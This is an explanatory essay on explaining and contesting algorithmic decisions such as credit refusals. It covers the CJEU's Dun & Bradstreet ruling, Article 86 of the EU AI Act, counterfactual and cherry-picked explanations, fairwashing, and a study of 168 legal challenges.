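Sometimes more trust would improve decisions. Participants in the car experiment rejected right advice in 21 per cent of all their decisions and wrong advice in only 10 per cent. Mishra and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But a user who accepts all of the model's advice needs to know that the model is more accurate than they are on the cases at hand, and won't notice if conditions change and its accuracy falls.

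Some people distrust the use of a system rather than its accuracy. One retired officer wrote that "even explanations will not help in trusting fundamentally biased system". If police records reflect where officers have patrolled more than where crimes have occurred, an accurate explanation might show that a forecast relied on those records. The explanation would not make them fairer, so the officer would have no reason to trust the system more.

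## Accountability and the right to challenge a decision

The participants in those experiments could ignore a model's advice, but a loan applicant rejected by a model can't ignore the decision. The applicant needs somebody to answer for it and correct it if it is wrong. One party is accountable to another when it must answer to the other for a decision and can face consequences, such as a fine or an order to pay compensation. A bank may be accountable to a regulator, a court or its customers. A model can't be accountable because it can't pay a fine, so people and organisations must be accountable for its decisions.

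Accountability differs from transparency, which means making information available, because a lender could publish its whole model and still ignore every complaint. Accountability also differs from explanation, because a court can order a lender to compensate customers for unlawful refusals even if nobody knows how the model reached them. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it corrected. If a lender reverses a refusal after a complaint, that decision was contestable. But the lender is hardly accountable for refusing a thousand other people on the same bad grounds if nobody can penalise it for doing so.

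*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three purposes of an explanation. Justification concerns whether an organisation should use the model at all. Recourse tells a person how to get a better decision next time. Contestability, defined more narrowly than above, means giving people information they can use to demand that an organisation revoke a past decision. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove one. Recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that both sides want to cooperate, whereas an organisation whose decision is contested may prefer not to reveal its mistake.

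### Understanding a refusal without being able to contest it

Suppose a lender computes risk as 20 + 0.4 × the debt ratio − 1.5 × years in the current job, and refuses anyone with a risk above 30. Its records give an applicant a debt ratio of 50 and two years in her job, so her risk is 37 and the lender refuses her. It explains that her debts were too high and her time in the job too short. She understands the explanation, and it is faithful to the calculation, but it doesn't reveal that a clerk made a mistake and her true debt ratio is 30. With the correct ratio, her risk would have been 20 + 12 − 3 = 29, low enough for the loan.

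Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that research and regulation have focused on giving people reasons for decisions, although a challenge can also fail at four later points. The five failures might look like this for a refused loan:

| What is missing | The applicant's situation | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | She learns only that the lender refused her | An explanation |
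| Evidence | She knows the reasons but can't check them | Access to her data, comparable cases or a way to test the model |
| A forum | She can prove the error but has nowhere to take it | A compulsory appeal process |
| Standards | A reviewer hears her appeal but can decide it on any grounds | Published criteria |
| A remedy | The lender admits the error but leaves the refusal in place | A duty to correct the decision |

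### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

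Often one company calculates a person's credit score and another uses it to make a decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it. The court had not yet said how much the person could find out about the score.

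The CJEU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company replied that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. It had told the customer only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

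An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. The customer sued again, and the next court appointed an expert to work out what information the company owed her. This included her personal data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this disclosure was required by EU law.

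The CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation, because they cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Even if the calculation is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

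A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The ruling therefore bars an Austrian provision that generally denied access wherever it would reveal a trade secret. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's interpretation binds national courts throughout the EU, though the court does not decide the dispute itself.

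An intelligible explanation may still be hard to verify. The customer can understand a short account of the main factors more easily than a formula, but she could use the formula, perhaps with an expert's help, to recalculate her score. Under the ruling, she can use a separate right of access to check that her personal data are correct, which would help the loan applicant with the wrong debt ratio. The ruling also requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the score it reported differed from the assessment behind the refusal, but it doesn't give her a general right to test the model herself.

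### Article 86 of the AI Act and its timing

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. People can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the organisation based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include recruitment. They also include evaluating people's creditworthiness, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association.

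Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help a loan applicant even if a loan officer made the final decision after seeing a model's score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it gives no right to have the decision changed.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Its start date was 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. But the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect a few days earlier, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these sections will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns against assuming that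 the amendments postponed everything.

An applicant could therefore argue that Article 86 already applies, because it refers directly to the list in Annex III and the legislators did not postpone it. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The lender's argument seems stronger, because appearing on the list does not always make a system high-risk. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) explains that a provider may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. Someone who is refused a loan in December 2026 should probably not count on Article 86. If the refusal was fully automated, the GDPR offers a firmer basis for requesting an explanation, although a proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

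### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been 5,000 dollars higher". An algorithm usually finds these explanations by searching for a small change to the input that reverses the decision. The organisation can produce them with little effort and without revealing how the model works, and most people understand them.

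Many different counterfactuals are usually true of the same decision. The lender could tell the applicant with the wrong debt ratio either of two things:

- "You would have received the loan if your debt ratio had been 32.5 per cent or less."
- "You would have received the loan if you had been in your job for seven years."

The first statement exposes the error because she knows her debt ratio is 30. The second is just as true of the model but would lead her to wait five years for a loan she should already have. Huang and Grote discuss a similar mortgage case and conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. The bank could more easily show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct.

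Counterfactuals that help people contest a decision usually differ from those that help them do better next time. Advice for next time should concern things a person can change, such as savings, whereas evidence of discrimination often concerns things they can't easily change, such as race or age. Huang and Grote argue that applicants should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves a forbidden feature, even if a smaller change to another feature would also have reversed the decision.

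Checking for discrimination may take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a black woman who would have been accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a black man. With n yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to test, which is seven for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Even testing all of them could miss discrimination if the model infers race from postcodes.

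People also need to know what a counterfactual means in their own case. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient but would not if he ate meat. The pattern is generally reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But this patient has thalassaemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron, so the prediction is probably wrong for him. He can use the counterfactual to contest the prediction only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

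### Cherry-picked explanations

When several explanations are valid, the organisation can choose the one that suits it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant, Alice, who is told that she would have been accepted if she had earned 10,000 euros more and worked two more years. She would also have been accepted if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible, so it should have given her the second explanation. The paper calls an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the criterion that is supposed to govern the choice.

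The lender could avoid this charge by adopting a different criterion after seeing the candidate counterfactuals, for instance by saying that it reports only features applicants can change. This rule is sensible for advice about the future, but it would also hide every counterfactual about sex.

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch a provider that secretly avoided explanations involving sex, marital status or family relationships. The provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes. They generated ten explanations for each person in a set of census data and gave the auditor the code. The auditor would have found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but in eight of the first 100, an explanation with fewer changes was available. If discrepancies are independent and occur in 8 per cent of cases, an auditor who checks ten cases will find none about 43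 per cent of the time (0.92¹⁰).

The auditor's task is harder without the provider's random seeds, because honest explanations also vary between runs. In 25 of 100 comparisons of average results, explanations that avoided the sensitive features changed fewer features than unrestricted ones, so they would have looked better by the stated criterion. Even an auditor with all the code can check only that an explanation fits the stated procedure, since the provider may have tried other procedures without mentioning them. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standardised, reproducible procedures over attempts to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

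### Explanations that make an unfair model look fair

An organisation can also construct a misleading explanation of the whole model, a practice called fairwashing. Suppose a model decides on 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two groups, and approves 300 from group A and 250 from group B. The organisation then presents a simple surrogate model that makes the same decisions except that it approves 50 more people from group B. The surrogate agrees with the model in 95 per cent of cases, which makes it seem faithful, but it hides the disparity because it approves 60 per cent of each group.

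An auditor could find that the surrogate agrees with the model on every applicant from group A but on only 90 per cent of those from group B. Hinns and colleagues describe such a gap as a possible warning sign, but a surrogate built in good faith may also be less accurate for one group. Other researchers have shown that a model can discriminate against real people while common attribution methods make it look unbiased, because those methods test the model on artificial inputs, where it can behave differently.

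Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that post hoc explanations can't certify that a model reasons fairly. Whether a protected characteristic affects the reasoning is a causal question that observed data can't answer without further assumptions. An explanation can still reveal unfairness, as Alice's second counterfactual would have.

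### Explanations and evidence in 168 legal cases

Stewart studied 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people or authorities challenged decisions involving algorithms, to look for the effect of explanations and evidence. The cases came from 19 countries and concerned employment, credit, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. Stewart counted a case as successful if it led to a judgment for the claimant, a court order, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least 50,000 dollars.

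| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate of resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Full access meant having the input data, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. In one successful case, the American employment regulator obtained $365,000 from the company iTutorGroup after output data showed that its hiring software filtered out older applicants. In another, the defendant, Loomis, could not find out how COMPAS had weighted its inputs, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of his score at sentencing.

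The quality of the explanation made little difference. Claimants with evidence succeeded in 92 to 94 per cent of resolved cases, whether the organisation had given a detailed explanation, a partial one or none. Four claimants received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four failed.

As Stewart acknowledges, these figures don't show that access to evidence causes success. Lawyers may decline cases they can't prove, claimants may drop a case when the evidence reveals no wrongdoing, and claimants with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. Resources also matter, since government agencies and well-funded organisations had access in all 85 of their resolved cases. But among claimants with private lawyers, excluding cases against platforms, all 17 with access succeeded, compared with one of the eight without it.

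The coding may also exaggerate the difference. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. Claimants with specific claims probably have stronger cases regardless of access. Stewart coded all the cases alone. The number of resolved cases without access is 11 in one count and 13 in another.

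Claimants can have all the evidence they want and still lose if the law doesn't recognise their claim. All six cases that failed despite full access were against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for content their users post.

Stewart's main argument is about fair procedure and doesn't depend on the success rates. A claim should fail because the evidence doesn't support it, not because the claimant couldn't obtain the evidence.

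### Letting people test the model

Stewart proposes that people who receive an adverse decision should be able to test the system themselves. They would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the model that made the decision. They could then change their data up to 50 times and see how the score changed, without seeing the model's internal workings. Unlike an ordinary counterfactual explanation, this would let the affected person, rather than the organisation, choose what to vary.

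In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and changing her name instead raises it to 0.58. The change of year would be grounds for an appeal because it reverses the decision. The change of name doesn't reverse it, but could still be grounds for an appeal if it moved her up by more than 15 percentile points among the applicants. The employer would then have to justify the differences. It might argue that the graduation year is a legitimate sign of how recent her training is, and an independent reviewer would have to decide whether that reason was good enough.

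Organisations might cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced inspections and compulsory records of how the system processes test and real cases. Applicants could also misuse the tests to reconstruct the model or infer other people's data, so the number of tests has to be limited.

### Combining explanations with audits and procedure

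Explanations can still be useful in such a system, because a person with 50 tests can't try all 1,023 combinations of ten characteristics and needs to know where to start. If the explanation mentions the debt ratio, the applicant knows which record to check first. Huang and Grote also propose letting people query the model several times. They would add case workers who know the law, the subject and earlier disputes, because people often don't realise which facts about themselves matter. For example, a job applicant with bipolar disorder might not connect it with a low score on a personality test until a case worker suggested testing the effect of that score.

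Audits can find patterns that no single applicant could see. The evidence against iTutorGroup, for instance, came from comparing many applicants. But an audit that finds a 3 per cent disparity between groups doesn't show that the model treated a particular person wrongly, so audits and individual challenges complement each other. An auditor could require the organisation to choose its explanation method in advance and always test the effect of protected characteristics, which would make it harder to cherry-pick explanations. If the organisation used a transparent model, as Rudin recommends for such decisions, applicants could recalculate their own results.

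All this costs money, and some critics of a right to explanation would spend it differently. Huang and Grote discuss proposals to assess a model's effects on society as a whole, or to have independent institutions establish its safety, as they do for medicines. They object that these approaches give the affected individual no role. But they accept that detailed knowledge of a model can help people manipulate it, and that already privileged people are better placed to do so. They leave open how much cost is acceptable.
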